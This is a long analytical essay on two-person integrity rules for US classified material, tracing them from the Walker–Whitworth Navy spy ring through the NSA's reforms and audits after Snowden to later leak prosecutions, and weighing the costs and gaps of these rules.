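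Everyone on a network must have the same key, so a copy from the least important ship exposes the whole network's messages. Custodians also receive keys early. *The Communications Security Material System* (Dillon, Fox and colleagues, 1992), a study by four Marine and Army captains, reports that Marine units held one month of current keys and three months in reserve. Someone alone with those keys could sell copies of them months ahead, and the buyer could read messages as they were sent. Expired keys are also valuable if the buyer has recorded the old traffic.

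If users know a key has been lost, they can limit the damage by changing it. When units lost copies of a joint key package during the Gulf War buildup, every force using it had to change keys, which was disruptive but restored security. But users won't know to change a key that someone has secretly photographed.

### What Walker and Whitworth could reach

In late 1967 Walker, a watch officer in the message center of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia, copied a key list and took it to the Soviet embassy in Washington. From 1971 to 1974 he was the custodian of keying material on the supply ship *Niagara Falls*, which gave him more reason than anyone else to open the safe. According to Crypto Museum, a website on cipher machines, he supplied key lists for several types of machine.

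Walker retired in 1976, but by then he had recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman and friend. Whitworth worked in communications on the island of Diego Garcia, on three ships and at a naval station in Alameda, California, and in some of these jobs he was a custodian himself. By some accounts, he took keys out to a van at Alameda, photographed them and returned them. Prosecutors put his earnings at $332,000. Walker also recruited his brother Arthur, who worked for a defense contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor on the carrier *Nimitz*.

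The ring ended because Walker's former wife, who had known about the spying for years, went to the FBI. The Navy didn't catch any of the ring's members through its own controls.

Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker, according to an article by the historian John Prados quoted in EagleSpeak's *Spy Tale* (2010). Weinberger listed weapons and sensor data, naval tactics, and the readiness of American forces among the things Moscow had learned about. The director of naval intelligence told the court sentencing Whitworth that the losses could have had "war-winning implications" for the Soviets. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, reportedly said the keys had let the Soviets read more than a million messages.

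The figure of a million is the least reliable of these claims, because Yurchenko returned to the Soviet Union within months. The admiral may have had reason to stress the damage, since he was writing for a judge who was about to pass sentence. But the general conclusion is hard to dispute, because the Soviets had both the keys and American cipher machines, which North Korea had captured with the intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968. A 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article compared the case with Ultra, the Allied reading of German messages in the Second World War, which the Germans generally failed to notice. Unlike the Allies, the Soviets never fought the war in which their access to American messages would have mattered most.

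### Witnesses to the wrong thing

The custody rules of Walker's time called for a second person at certain moments. The US Army Signal School's *Control of Cryptomaterial* is a training booklet from the 1960s or early 1970s, judging by the commands it names. It describes a single accountable custodian for each account, with another officer witnessing the inventory or the destruction of material. When a custodian left, the old and new custodians counted everything together.

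These checks would catch a custodian who had lost a key list or sold the original, but not one who had photographed it. In a 2005 master's thesis on the Navy's fleet broadcasts (abstract reproduced in Whitecaps, 2005), the Army officer Laura Heath wrote that the auditing methods were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying". She also thought that far too many people had access, and that responsibility was spread over so many organizations that gaps opened between them.

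Former Navy radiomen have criticized Heath's thesis in comments under a post by the security expert Schneier (2005). Several pointed out that Heath had the wrong machine, because the KW-7 carried two-way teletype traffic and the fleet broadcast used the KW-37. The mistake doesn't affect her argument about custody, because Walker had sold the KW-37 keys as well, as one of them conceded.

Defense Department policy already required two witnesses to sign for the destruction of any Top Secret document, but investigators found in 1985 that many parts of the department ignored this. Navy rules also allowed one person to access keying material alone between inventories, so no two-person check applied when Walker was copying it. Dillon and colleagues say that this was how he was able to steal it.

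### The Stilwell review and the date of the rule

Five weeks after Walker's arrest, Weinberger set up a commission under the retired Army general Richard Stilwell. It covered the whole Defense Department, though people sometimes describe it as a Navy review. Its members included the director of the NSA and Fred Iklé, the former RAND researcher, who was by then under secretary of defense for policy.

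*Keeping the Nation's Secrets*, the 1985 report of the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, contained 63 recommendations. One was that employees should generally not work alone where Top Secret material was in use or stored, although department heads could grant waivers. Another was to control copying more tightly, and one option for doing so was to have two people at the photocopier.

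Until 1975, the Department of Defense formally authorized everyone with access to cryptographic material, hundreds of thousands of people. It dropped the program because the paperwork seemed to outweigh the benefit. Walker had been spying for about eight years by then. The commission proposed a narrower screening program for people with long-term access to large quantities of keys or to especially sensitive ones, who would have to agree to a polygraph test if asked. The department later set up such a program, which covers people who load keys into equipment but not those who only operate the equipment.

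The commission could not rely on ordinary background checks because reinvestigations were too slow. By its own figures, about 700,000 people were due for one every five years, but investigators were completing roughly 27,000 cases a year. At that rate, one round would have taken 26 years.

The Stilwell report's section on cryptographic material doesn't propose pairing people, so the report is not the origin of two-person integrity (TPI) for keys. Dillon and colleagues write that the Navy Department introduced TPI after the Walker–Whitworth case surfaced, which means the order came between May 1985 and March 1992, the date of their paper. A retired Navy cryptologist, commenting under Schneier's post, remembered it as part of the immediate aftermath. A national instruction, *Control of Top Secret Keying Material*, is dated 2 May 1989 in a list reproduced by STIG Viewer, a website of government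 security checklists. The U.S. Air Force also applies TPI to all Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generates them. So 1989 is the best date for a requirement across the services, and the Navy probably acted sooner.

### Two combinations, A and B

The Navy's 1992 version of the two-person rule covered classified keys from when a unit collected them until it destroyed them. Two people had to sign for the keys and destroy them. Whenever the keys were out of their double-locked container, two cleared people had to watch them constantly, including while loading them into a machine.

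Under the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), each container has an "A" and a "B" combination, and no one may know both, change both, or test both after a change. A locksmith can prepare the lock, but the person entitled to each combination must choose and enter it. If someone learns both, the unit must change them, count everything inside and report a security incident.

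A key is also exposed while it sits in a machine, so the Navy requires protection there. Two people can stay in sight of each other and the equipment, or a camera can cover the equipment constantly. Alternatively, the unit can put the machine in a cage or fix metal bars over the key card slot, securing either with two locks. With the bars in place, one operator can keep sending messages but cannot remove the card.

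For emergencies, the Navy keeps written copies of the combinations, each wrapped in foil and sealed in its own tamper-evident envelope. Both envelopes may be stored in the same container with a single lock. This is a weak point, because someone with access to that container could open both envelopes, photograph the keys and leave before the next monthly inspection found the broken seals. The rule would then detect the theft but not prevent it. That is still a large improvement on 1967, because the Navy would know that it had to replace the keys.

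The official courier services are exempt from two-person integrity (TPI) while material is in their custody, a gap similar to the one left by drug manufacturers' use of lone drivers. The Stilwell commission had already found that the armed forces' courier service lacked the facilities and secure vehicles it needed. By 2017 the Navy had also stopped requiring TPI for keys classified Secret or below, unless a local commander wanted it. If some of the keys that Walker and Whitworth copied were only Secret, one person could handle their modern equivalents.

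### Locks, safes and watch bills

The retired cryptologist called the new system a "scheduling nightmare". His command divided everyone into two groups, one that had the combination to the outer lock and one that had the combination to the inner lock, and someone from each group had to be available at all times.

Two-person control is harder than it sounds because absences are more likely to keep a safe shut. Suppose four people are responsible for a safe and each is unavailable 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If all four know the whole combination, the safe stays shut only when all four are away, which happens 0.01 percent of the time. If two know only part A of the combination and the other two know only part B, the safe stays shut whenever both members of either pair are away. That happens about 2 percent of the time, or about 200 times as often.

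Dillon and colleagues report that each Marine account needed at least four custodians, all at or above the rank of staff sergeant or its equivalent. The Navy doesn't seem to have published a total cost for TPI. As a rough guide, adding a second person to a communications room with one person on duty around the clock would take another 168 hours of work a week, or just over four full-time people. The cages and bars avoid some of this expense.

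Ships could meet the requirement fairly easily because they have plenty of radiomen and steel compartments. Marines in the field had much more trouble finding the extra safes and qualified people. By 1992 the Navy had granted waivers to tactical units, so TPI affected only those in garrison. In 2017 tactical units in the field were still exempt, as were the communications staffs of admirals deployed away from headquarters. Any other loss of TPI must be reported, which adds paperwork but lets the Navy replace a key that one person might have copied.

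### Would it have stopped them?

Walker and Whitworth most needed to be alone when they copied the keys. An attentive partner would have seen Walker take out a camera, and someone would have noticed that keys were missing when Whitworth took them to a van. A reader commenting on Schneier (2013), *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, argued that pairing suits keying material because people are moving a physical object through a set procedure, so simple observation is enough. That seems right, since a partner doesn't need to understand cryptography to know that nobody should be photographing the key list.

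TPI would have been less effective if Walker's partner trusted him. A watch officer could send a junior sailor on an errand and use a small camera within seconds. Crews were already signing destruction certificates without following the procedure, so some sailors would probably have signed for a colleague who went to the safe alone. TPI would have made Walker's copying riskier and less frequent, but over many years he would likely have found some opportunities.

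Walker might also have recruited the partner. He persuaded three people to spy for him, although none was the second person at his own safe. He recruited Whitworth to replace his own access, and could choose someone he knew well. Under TPI, Whitworth would have needed an accomplice with the other combination at each new posting, and he had about five postings between 1975 and 1983. If each approach had a 10 percent chance of being reported to the authorities, the chance of exposure by the fifth would have been 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent.

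That 10 percent is a guess, and the family's history is a reason to treat it with caution. Walker's wife kept his secret for well over a decade. His daughter Laura, who was in the Army, refused to spy for him but did not promptly report him. Colleagues have less reason than relatives to stay silent, but a colleague who refused to spy might still not report the approach.

Two-person integrity for keys would not have stopped Michael Walker from taking documents from the *Nimitz* or Arthur Walker from taking them from the contractor. The Stilwell commission's proposals on working alone and photocopying addressed that problem more directly. No custody rule could have prevented the exchanges with the Soviets, which took place far from any safe.

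### Keys that nobody handles

David Winters, who says he helped introduce the new system, wrote in a comment on Schneier's 2005 post that the answer to spies like Walker was to replace the old way of producing, distributing and handling keys. He had in mind over-the-air rekeying, in which operators first load a machine with a key used only to protect other keys. Headquarters then encrypts each new traffic key with that key and sends it by radio. The machine decrypts the traffic key internally, so nobody on the ship has a key list to photograph.

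The Army used this method for some systems in the Gulf War, and Dillon and colleagues report that it wanted an almost paperless system. Convenience was as strong a motive as security. Marine custodians drove long distances across the desert to collect paper keys and could not keep up once the offensive began.

Giving fewer people access to a key can protect it better than making them work in pairs. In a made-up example, 1,000 people can reach a network's key, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing to sell it. The chance that at least one is willing is 9.5 percent. A two-person rule that lets through 28 percent of attempts, as in the first worked example, cuts the chance of a successful sale to 2.8 percent. Electronic distribution that leaves only 100 people with access cuts it to 1 percent without any pairing. Using both cuts it to about 0.3 percent, with fewer pairs to schedule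 than under the two-person rule alone.

But someone still has to load the first key, and a spy who copies it and records the radio signals can recover every traffic key sent under it. A single theft could then be as useful to a spy as a stack of the old paper lists. Physical keys also remain in use. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a current checklist, calls for removing keys from some unattended equipment and locking them in a safe or a separate room.

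The Navy combines encryption with two-person control. The keys stored in its management computers are encrypted, so it treats the files as unclassified. Extracting a Top Secret key from the device that processes the keys requires two people with the right privileges.

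## The NSA after Snowden

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 government documents that she had copied from a classified network onto rewritable compact discs. The Defense Department had banned flash drives in late 2008, after one carried malicious software into its networks, but the ban didn't cover discs. Manning worked in a room with other analysts. She later wrote in an online chat that nobody suspected anything when she brought in discs labeled as music and lip-synced to Lady Gaga while the files copied.

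On 28 November 2010, as newspapers began publishing the diplomatic cables among these documents, the department announced new rules on removable media. Technicians were to stop classified computers from writing to discs and drives. Two people had to handle any transfer still needed from a classified system to an unclassified one. In March 2011 officials told a Senate committee that they had disabled writing on 88 percent of the machines on the department's Secret-level network. The other 12 percent kept it for operational reasons, under controls such as designated kiosks that required two people.

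The military therefore had a two-person rule for copying data well before June 2013, when journalists began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA's center in Hawaii. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department but runs its own Top Secret network, and it isn't clear how far the 2010 order applied there. At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2013, an interviewer asked the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, whether it hadn't learned its lesson from Manning. According to the interview transcript, *Clear and Present Danger*, Alexander replied that Snowden was a system administrator whose job was to move data, and who had thumb drives and other tools for doing it. Any ban on removable media has to exempt some people, and the NSA's exemption covered system administrators, who had the widest access.

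### What Snowden could reach

System administrators set up and maintain the computers that other people use, so they have privileged access, meaning broader permissions than ordinary users have. Snowden ran the Hawaii center's SharePoint servers, which staff used to share documents. According to Alexander, his job was to make sure the right information was on them. Someone with that job could open and move large numbers of files without attracting attention.

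Snowden's access was limited, according to the official account. Alexander told the House Intelligence Committee on 18 June 2013 that an administrator like Snowden could help run the network and the web servers that were open to everyone on it (*House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*). He said the database of Americans' phone records was in a separately controlled area that required special certificates, and he wasn't aware that Snowden had ever had access to it. He added that investigators didn't yet have all the facts. At Aspen a month later, Alexander denied Snowden's claim that he could have listened to the president's conversations.

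The NSA already required a form of dual authorization for searches of those phone records. Deputy director Chris Inglis told the House Intelligence Committee that an analyst had to write down why a number might be connected to a terrorist plot, and that one of 22 trained people had to approve the search. They approved fewer than 300 numbers in 2012. A court had set these terms to protect Americans' privacy. Judging by what Alexander announced afterwards, an administrator could copy the agency's own documents without such approval.

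The fullest official account of the NSA's response is the Department of Defense Inspector General's 2016 audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, since declassified with heavy redactions. According to the Inspector General, Snowden removed about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Snowden has disputed official totals of this size and has said that they include files he only touched. Alexander said at Aspen that the NSA had good insight into which files Snowden had viewed and which he had downloaded, but wouldn't give even an order of magnitude.

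Accounts also differ on whether colleagues gave Snowden their passwords. Reuters reported in November 2013 that he might have persuaded 20 to 25 fellow workers to do so by telling them he needed the passwords for his job. In January 2014 Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking large numbers of co-workers. The next month NBC News published an NSA memo to Congress about one case. According to the memo, a civilian employee typed a password into Snowden's computer at his request, and Snowden captured it without the employee's knowledge. The employee later resigned. The memo is the agency's own account, and it doesn't confirm the larger number Reuters reported.

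### What a partner would have seen

A partner sitting beside Snowden would have seen some of his acts, but few of them would have looked wrong.

Gathering the documents was the least suspicious part of what Snowden did, because it resembled his work. An official told NPR in September 2013 that people had seen him moving documents, and that this was his job. If a partner had asked what he was doing, he could have answered truthfully that he was moving documents. To object, the partner would have needed to know which files the center's servers were supposed to hold and notice that Snowden was collecting others.

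Copying to removable media was easier to spot, because most staff had no reason to do it and an administrator should have been able to name the task that required it. But administrators did sometimes have good reasons, which made the partner's job harder. If administrators make 1,000 legitimate transfers for every theft, and a partner challenges half of the thefts and 1 percent of the legitimate transfers, the partner will make 20 mistaken challenges for every theft caught. Most people would stop asking after being wrong that often. A written request that lists the files and the recipient would help, because the partner could compare the list with what is on the screen.

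If the NSA's memo about the captured password is accurate, a second person was present when Snowden captured it and made the capture possible. This colleague wasn't colluding, and probably thought that helping an administrator was part of the job. A formal partner might have made the same mistake. A partner at the keyboard also wouldn't have been there when Snowden carried the files out of the building. Only a search at the exit could have caught him then, and it could easily have missed a memory card.

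Snowden wrote in his 2019 memoir that he was the only employee in the Hawaii office responsible for information sharing. To apply the two-person rule to him, the NSA would first have had to find a second person who understood the work.

### From proposal to pilot in 2013

At the June hearing, Alexander said the NSA was working with the director of national intelligence on a two-person rule for system administrators and on a way to block people from taking information out. He said the agency had about a thousand system administrators but was still counting them. Most were contractors, he said, because the agency had moved much of its information technology work to outside companies 12 or 13 years earlier.

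Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*, an article on the hearing, described the rule as one of several measures under consideration. It would require two people "with comparable levels of authority and experience" to be present before anyone could access highly sensitive data, even for maintenance. This is close to the Air Force's requirement that each member of a pair be able to detect a wrong act. It also makes the rule expensive, because the second person would usually have to be another administrator.

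Alexander gave more detail at Aspen on 18 July. The NSA would let only a few administrators, instead of all, write to removable media, and would apply a two-person rule to those few. It would lock its server rooms so that entry required two people. He also wanted to encrypt the data so that a thief could not read it, and to move to a shared computing system that would make this practical. He described most of these measures in the future tense, and said that the NSA was piloting them for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

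Press reports of the same event disagree about how far the agency had got. Defense Daily's *Gen. Alexander Vows New Security Measures In Wake Of Snowden Affair* described two-person authentication for moving documents as a step under consideration. CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA*, which includes remarks Alexander made after leaving the stage, reported that the agency had implemented the rule and that its server rooms were now locked. Most likely, the rule was in force at some NSA sites by mid-July 2013, and the rest of the agency, the Pentagon and the other intelligence agencies had yet to adopt it.

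Alexander told reporters that there were some 15,000 sites to fix. That figure probably covers the whole Defense Department rather than the NSA alone, because a thousand administrators could not have staffed that many sites, and the department at the time often gave 15,000 as the number of its separate networks. CBS News quoted him as saying that some sites were small and had only one system administrator. Such a site can hire a second administrator, wait for one to travel there, or accept remote approval instead.

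At the same forum, Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, said that the military doesn't let people do anything alone with a nuclear weapon, and suggested that the Pentagon might monitor intelligence workers in the same way. The comparison works for the locked rooms, which are much like a no-lone zone, but less well for the administrators' other work. A team servicing a warhead follows a written checklist, so any departure is obvious, but an administrator trying to fix a fault often has to improvise.

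In August 2013 Alexander told a conference in New York that the NSA intended to cut its system administrators by about 90 percent and automate most of their work. He said the agency had been using people for tasks that machines were probably better at, such as transferring data and securing networks. With a hundred administrators instead of a thousand, the agency would have far fewer people to screen and to pair under the two-person rule. But the software that replaced the others would need similar powers, and anyone who could change that software could use them, so each remaining administrator could do more damage.

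By September, the agency said it had fully implemented part of the rule. Lonny Anderson, its chief technology officer, told NPR that all the places where staff could copy data to removable media were now under two-person control.

### The Secure-the-Net audit

The NSA grouped its reforms into a campaign called Secure-the-Net, which began in June 2013 and grew to 40 initiatives. The initiatives were meant to tighten controls on computer systems and data and to increase oversight of staff. The director asked for all 40 to be finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had finished 34.

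At the request of Congress, the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven NSA initiatives on privileged access from January to July 2016. The auditors chose these seven because they thought the risks there were higher. They visited NSA headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They found two initiatives effective, two partly implemented and three not effective.

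| Initiative | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different powers | Effective | The NSA had defined the tiers and a policy for each |
| Count the system administrators | Effective | The NSA had counted them and removed access that some didn't need |
| Require two people to enter data centers and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked equipment and no guidance on keys |
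| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial | Some high-risk administrators were left out |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effective | The monitoring didn't cover all of them |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective | The number rose |

The auditors did not choose the initiatives or the sites at random, so the three-sevenths failure rate they found may not hold for all 40 initiatives. They also did not visit Hawaii, where Snowden had worked.

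To test the two-person rule, the auditors reviewed procedures and logs, interviewed the managers of the rooms, and tried to get into the server racks. The NSA followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter the rooms. But in Texas, Utah and at the North Carolina laboratory, the auditors saw unlocked racks and other sensitive equipment. The agency had no guidance on managing the keys.

Unlocked server racks matter less if two people must enter the room together, but they still make it harder for one to monitor the other. Two technicians replacing a disk can open only the rack they came to service if the others are locked. If every rack is open, an honest technician has to watch the other's hands constantly and could miss something in a moment's distraction. The NSA had some warning of problems with its servers, because its inspector general had issued a classified audit of server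 security in June 2015.

Even with perfect control of the rooms, an administrator could usually have copied files over the network from a desk. Alexander's other proposal, the two-person rule for removable media, addressed what Snowden did more directly. The published audit contains little about whether that rule worked, because the government blacked out most of the 40 initiatives.

The two-stage authentication described in the audit is a form of two-factor authentication, not a two-person rule. It wouldn't have stopped Snowden from using his own account, but it could have made a colleague's captured password much less useful if the colleague kept the second factor. The NSA had not extended the requirement to all its system and network administrators, and the auditors found that it had no formal process for choosing which ones to include first.

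Before the reforms, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. It gave the director of national intelligence a figure in June 2013, but could not support it when the auditors asked. Officials said the figure came from a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had.

Between July and September 2013, the NSA revoked privileged access for one group of users and made each of them justify getting it back, but it did not do this for the other privileged users. Its records listed the reduction in privileged users as complete in July, when this process had just begun and a month before they listed the count of administrators as complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the NSA should have treated the new count as a starting point instead of reporting it as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

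The NSA authorizes data transfer agents to move data with removable media, an exemption that Snowden also had through his job. The agency's list of these agents had become corrupted in the months before his disclosures, so in January 2014 it made everyone apply again. By March it had received fewer applications than its earlier estimate of the number of agents, and it declared that it had finished reducing their number.

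That comparison could have shown a fall when the number had risen. Suppose an agency has 1,000 agents, wrongly believes it has 2,000, and receives 1,200 applications. It would report a cut of 800 when it had added 200. The government has withheld the real figures, but the auditors found that the number of approved agents rose consistently over the following year. The NSA's deputy chief information officer told them that the purpose had been to vet the agents properly, not to reduce their number.

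Some of the rise in privileged users may have come from better records, if the new process gradually registered people who already had the access. That would be less worrying than new grants of access, but it would also mean that the NSA still had not identified everyone with privileged access well after it said the job was done.

### The agency's reply

Auditors traced the three ineffective initiatives to the lack of an overall strategy. Working groups had chosen the initiatives without recording their discussions or deciding how to tell when each was complete. Officials wrote up some initiatives only after reporting them finished. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, nearly three years into the campaign.

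The NSA asked the auditors to soften a sentence saying that it had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. Its chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, wrote that the agency had acted tactically because it urgently needed to limit the insider threat. The auditors agreed that it had been reacting to events, but kept the sentence. Smithberger also said that finishing everything by June 2015 had not been feasible.

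Smithberger also objected that the audit implied an agency could eliminate insider risk. He wrote that the NSA relied on several layers of protection and that no single measure could remove all possibility of harm. He called the NSA's progress "a good news story". The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that some risk would always remain and that the NSA had reduced some of it, but maintained that the agency could have done more.

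In the summer of 2013, the NSA had just lost a huge number of documents and did not know whether anyone else was copying more, so it was probably right to lock the server rooms first and write the strategy later. Urgency is a poor explanation for unlocked racks in 2016, which a manager could have fixed in an afternoon with a set of keys and a sign-out sheet. The argument about layers is also weak, because layers make up for one another only if their gaps are in different places, and the NSA's monitoring, authentication and room controls all had gaps at the same time.

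The NSA agreed with all the recommendations, but the auditors found its response to three of them incomplete and asked for more. For instance, the NSA had not agreed to extend two-stage authentication to every system and network administrator.

### Findings from 2017 to 2022

A second audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), followed in December of that year. It covered Secure-the-Enterprise, the broader campaign that succeeded Secure-the-Net. The government blacked out nearly all of the text, but left a heading stating that the NSA had to do more to meet the goals of four initiatives. The recommendations are partly legible, including one to identify every desktop computer on the NSA's network and work out how to monitor those where nobody was tracking user activity. Eight of the ten recommendations were still unresolved, meaning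 management had not agreed to them or had not proposed actions that would address them.

In July 2018 the NSA's inspector general, Robert Storch, published an unclassified version of his office's semiannual report to Congress for the first time. It covered October 2017 to March 2018 and found that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centers and equipment rooms. The Daily Beast's coverage quoted an anonymous former NSA employee who said most operators knew how to get material from the classified networks onto the internet without a USB drive. If that was right, a two-person rule for removable media would have left other routes open.

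A year later, Defense One (2019) reported that the inspector general was still criticizing data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. ClearanceJobs (2022) found the same criticism in the report for April to September 2021, more than eight years after Alexander first proposed the rule. The wording on this and two other problems, inaccurate security plans and removable media that staff had not properly scanned for viruses, is almost the same in each report, so the inspector general was probably carrying forward open recommendations, not inspecting the rooms again each time. The 2021 report is therefore good evidence that the NSA hadn't satisfied its inspector general, but weak evidence about how many rooms still lacked the control.

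Other parts of the agency's security did improve. The NSA Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) rated eight areas of information security and found that the agency was applying its policies consistently in six of them, up from one in fiscal year 2020. The ratings cover broad subjects such as identity management and security training, so they don't show whether two people now enter the server rooms together.

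That report also described gaps in the records an investigator would need after a breach of the rules. Between March and June 2021, eleven systems appeared not to be sending records of their use to the NSA's central auditing system. One of them had sent nothing for about 18 months, and roughly six months of its records were permanently lost. The auditing system exists mainly to check compliance with surveillance law, but an organization that relies on logs instead of a second person to guard against leaks also has to check that the logs are arriving.

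### Staff, time and money

The main drawback of the two-person rule for the NSA was the extra staff time it took. Alexander said at Aspen that administrators needed removable media to do their work, and that the new restrictions made the job "twice as hard". That is about right if he meant the staff hours needed for each transfer, since two people now had to do what one had done before.

As a rough estimate, if 1,000 administrators each spent a tenth of their hours on tasks that required a partner, the partners' time would equal that of 100 full-time people. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, they would cost $20 million annually. Cutting the number of administrators to 100 would reduce this to $2 million if the proportion stayed the same, though those who remained would probably spend more of their time on sensitive work. Neither figure includes locks, software, or the extra cost at sites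 that had only one administrator, which could be a whole salary per site.

Later findings suggest that the agency lacked staff and money for such checks. According to ClearanceJobs, the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency did not have enough personnel for two-person validation of the instructions that direct its electronic surveillance. In 2017, an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General recommended that the NSA estimate the cost of enhanced random inspections of people at the entrances to all its sites, and that it inspect continuously at the highest-risk locations until funding arrived. A heading in the audit indicates that the agency carried out fewer inspections after its new campaign began.

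### Whistleblowers

Another objection is that the rule would stop whistleblowers as well as spies from copying documents, because a partner cannot tell them apart. Snowden said that he acted to expose unlawful surveillance. The rule may also discourage employees from looking for evidence of crimes, because a colleague will see what they open.

Officials usually answer that an employee with a concern should take it to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. This doesn't require copying anything, because the employee can tell the inspector where a document is, and the inspector, who has the necessary clearance, can retrieve it. Alexander added at Aspen that the courts, Congress and the Justice Department already oversaw the surveillance programs and that the agency reported its own mistakes to them. He said the programs were kept secret to hide them from terrorists,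 not from the public.

Snowden and the NSA dispute whether he tried these channels. He told the *Washington Post* that he had raised his concerns with several superiors and colleagues. In May 2014 the NSA released one email in which he asked its lawyers whether executive orders could override laws, and said it had found no record of a complaint. As a contractor, he had weaker legal protection against retaliation than a government employee. Congress extended the main protections for intelligence employees to contractors only in January 2018.

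The official answer is strongest when someone has broken the agency's rules, because an inspector can compare what happened with what the rules allow, but it is much weaker when the concern is about the rules themselves. A secret court had approved the collection of Americans' phone records, and the congressional committees knew about it, so an inspector general would probably have told Snowden that the program was authorized. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never permitted the program. The American Civil Liberties Union could bring that case because one of the leaked documents was a court order to its own phone company. At the June 2013 hearing, Representative Jan Schakowsky told the officials that they would have been better off discussing the program openly from the start.

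This argument supports some disclosure, but it doesn't show that one administrator should decide alone what to disclose. Snowden took far more than the documents about domestic phone records, and his own judgment was the only check on what he gave to journalists. Being able to act without a partner would also have helped someone who wanted to sell the files, as Walker had sold the Navy's keys. An agency that wants both security and accountability would do better to keep the two-person rule and strengthen its reporting channels, for example by letting employees report directly to someone outside the agency who can challenge a secret legal interpretation.

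The two-person rule can also protect the people the NSA might spy on. In September 2013 the agency's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 substantiated cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. In one case, on his first day with access, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. A second person whose approval was required could have asked about the search's foreign intelligence purpose and stopped it.

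## Leaks from intelligence agencies after 2013

The two-person rule that the NSA adopted after Snowden covered server rooms and copying to removable media. Most people who handle secrets rarely enter a server room or use removable media. They read reports on a screen and print a few. Five prosecutions since 2013 illustrate how much one person could still do alone.

| Person | Role | Material | Period | How it came to light |
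|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Martin | Contractor at the NSA and other agencies | Paper and digital files from at least four agencies | Late 1990s to August 2016 | A security company's staff contacted the NSA |
| Joshua Schulte | CIA software developer | Hacking tools and documents about them | Spring 2016 | WikiLeaks published them in March 2017 |
| Reality Winner | NSA contract translator | One printed report | May 2017 | Journalists showed officials a copy |
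| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard computer technician | Intelligence reports posted in online chat groups | 2022 to April 2023 | The documents spread to public websites |
| Asif Rahman | CIA analyst | Printed reports, two of them on Israeli plans to strike Iran | Spring to autumn 2024 | The two reports appeared on social media |

A jury convicted Schulte, and the other four pleaded guilty. Prosecutors did not accuse any colleague of helping them, so there is no known collusion in these cases. Martin may not have leaked anything, since he admitted only to keeping the documents.

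### One page or fifty terabytes

Winner, a former Air Force linguist, worked at the NSA's center in Georgia. According to the FBI's affidavit, she printed a classified report on 9 May 2017 and mailed it to a news outlet. The report described Russian attempts to hack American election systems. When the journalists showed officials a copy to check that it was genuine, the NSA found that six people had printed it. Of the six, only Winner had emailed the outlet from a work computer. FBI agents arrested her on 3 June, and a judge later sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

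No two-person rule is known to have covered what Winner did. It was a bypass, although she didn't have to look for a gap, because staff printed reports every day. Winner translated Persian, and she told the FBI that she had no need to know what was in the report. An approver could have caught her without any technical skill, just by asking why a Persian translator wanted a paper copy of a report on Russian hackers.

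According to court records, Rahman printed two Top Secret documents on 17 October 2024, took them home, photographed them and passed them on. They were on social media the next day. The FBI arrested him less than four weeks later, about as quickly as it had arrested Winner. But he had been taking other documents home since the spring without being stopped. There is no sign that anyone else had to approve the printing, so this was also a bypass.

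Martin worked for at least seven companies that supplied staff to the government. According to prosecutors in the *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), agents who searched his home and car in August 2016 found six boxes of paper and, by a conservative estimate, fifty terabytes of digital data. Many of the marked documents were in the open in his home office or car. One was a plan for an operation against a known enemy, and Martin had no direct part in that operation. Prosecutors wrote that as a trusted insider he had been able to defeat "myriad, expensive controls".

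The NSA's reforms did not stop Martin from taking documents. The plea agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (2019), describes twenty of the documents he took. At least seven date from 2014 or later, after the NSA had said that all copying to removable media was under two-person control. The newest is a Cyber Command document dated 17 August 2016, ten days before the search.

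It's harder to say how Martin got past the rule, or whether he ever encountered it. He took both paper and digital files, but prosecutors did not specify how each of the twenty documents left, or from which building. Anything he carried out on paper bypassed the rule. If he copied the NSA's 2014 reports to a drive at an NSA site, then either he found an uncontrolled machine, which would also be a bypass, or a second person let him do it, which would be a failed check. "Bypass" best describes his nearly twenty years of taking material home, but some of the thefts may have involved failed checks.

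Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA developer, also took work home. He did so from 2010 until 2015, so he too continued after the reforms began. He pleaded guilty to the same offense as Martin in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Nghia Hoang Pho* (2017).

### What it would take to cover printing

An agency could require a second person to approve every printout, but this would take a lot of staff time. If 20,000 staff each printed five documents a day and each approval took two minutes, the approvals would take about 3,300 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 400 people. With 100,000 requests a day, nearly all of them innocent, the approvers would also soon stop reading them.

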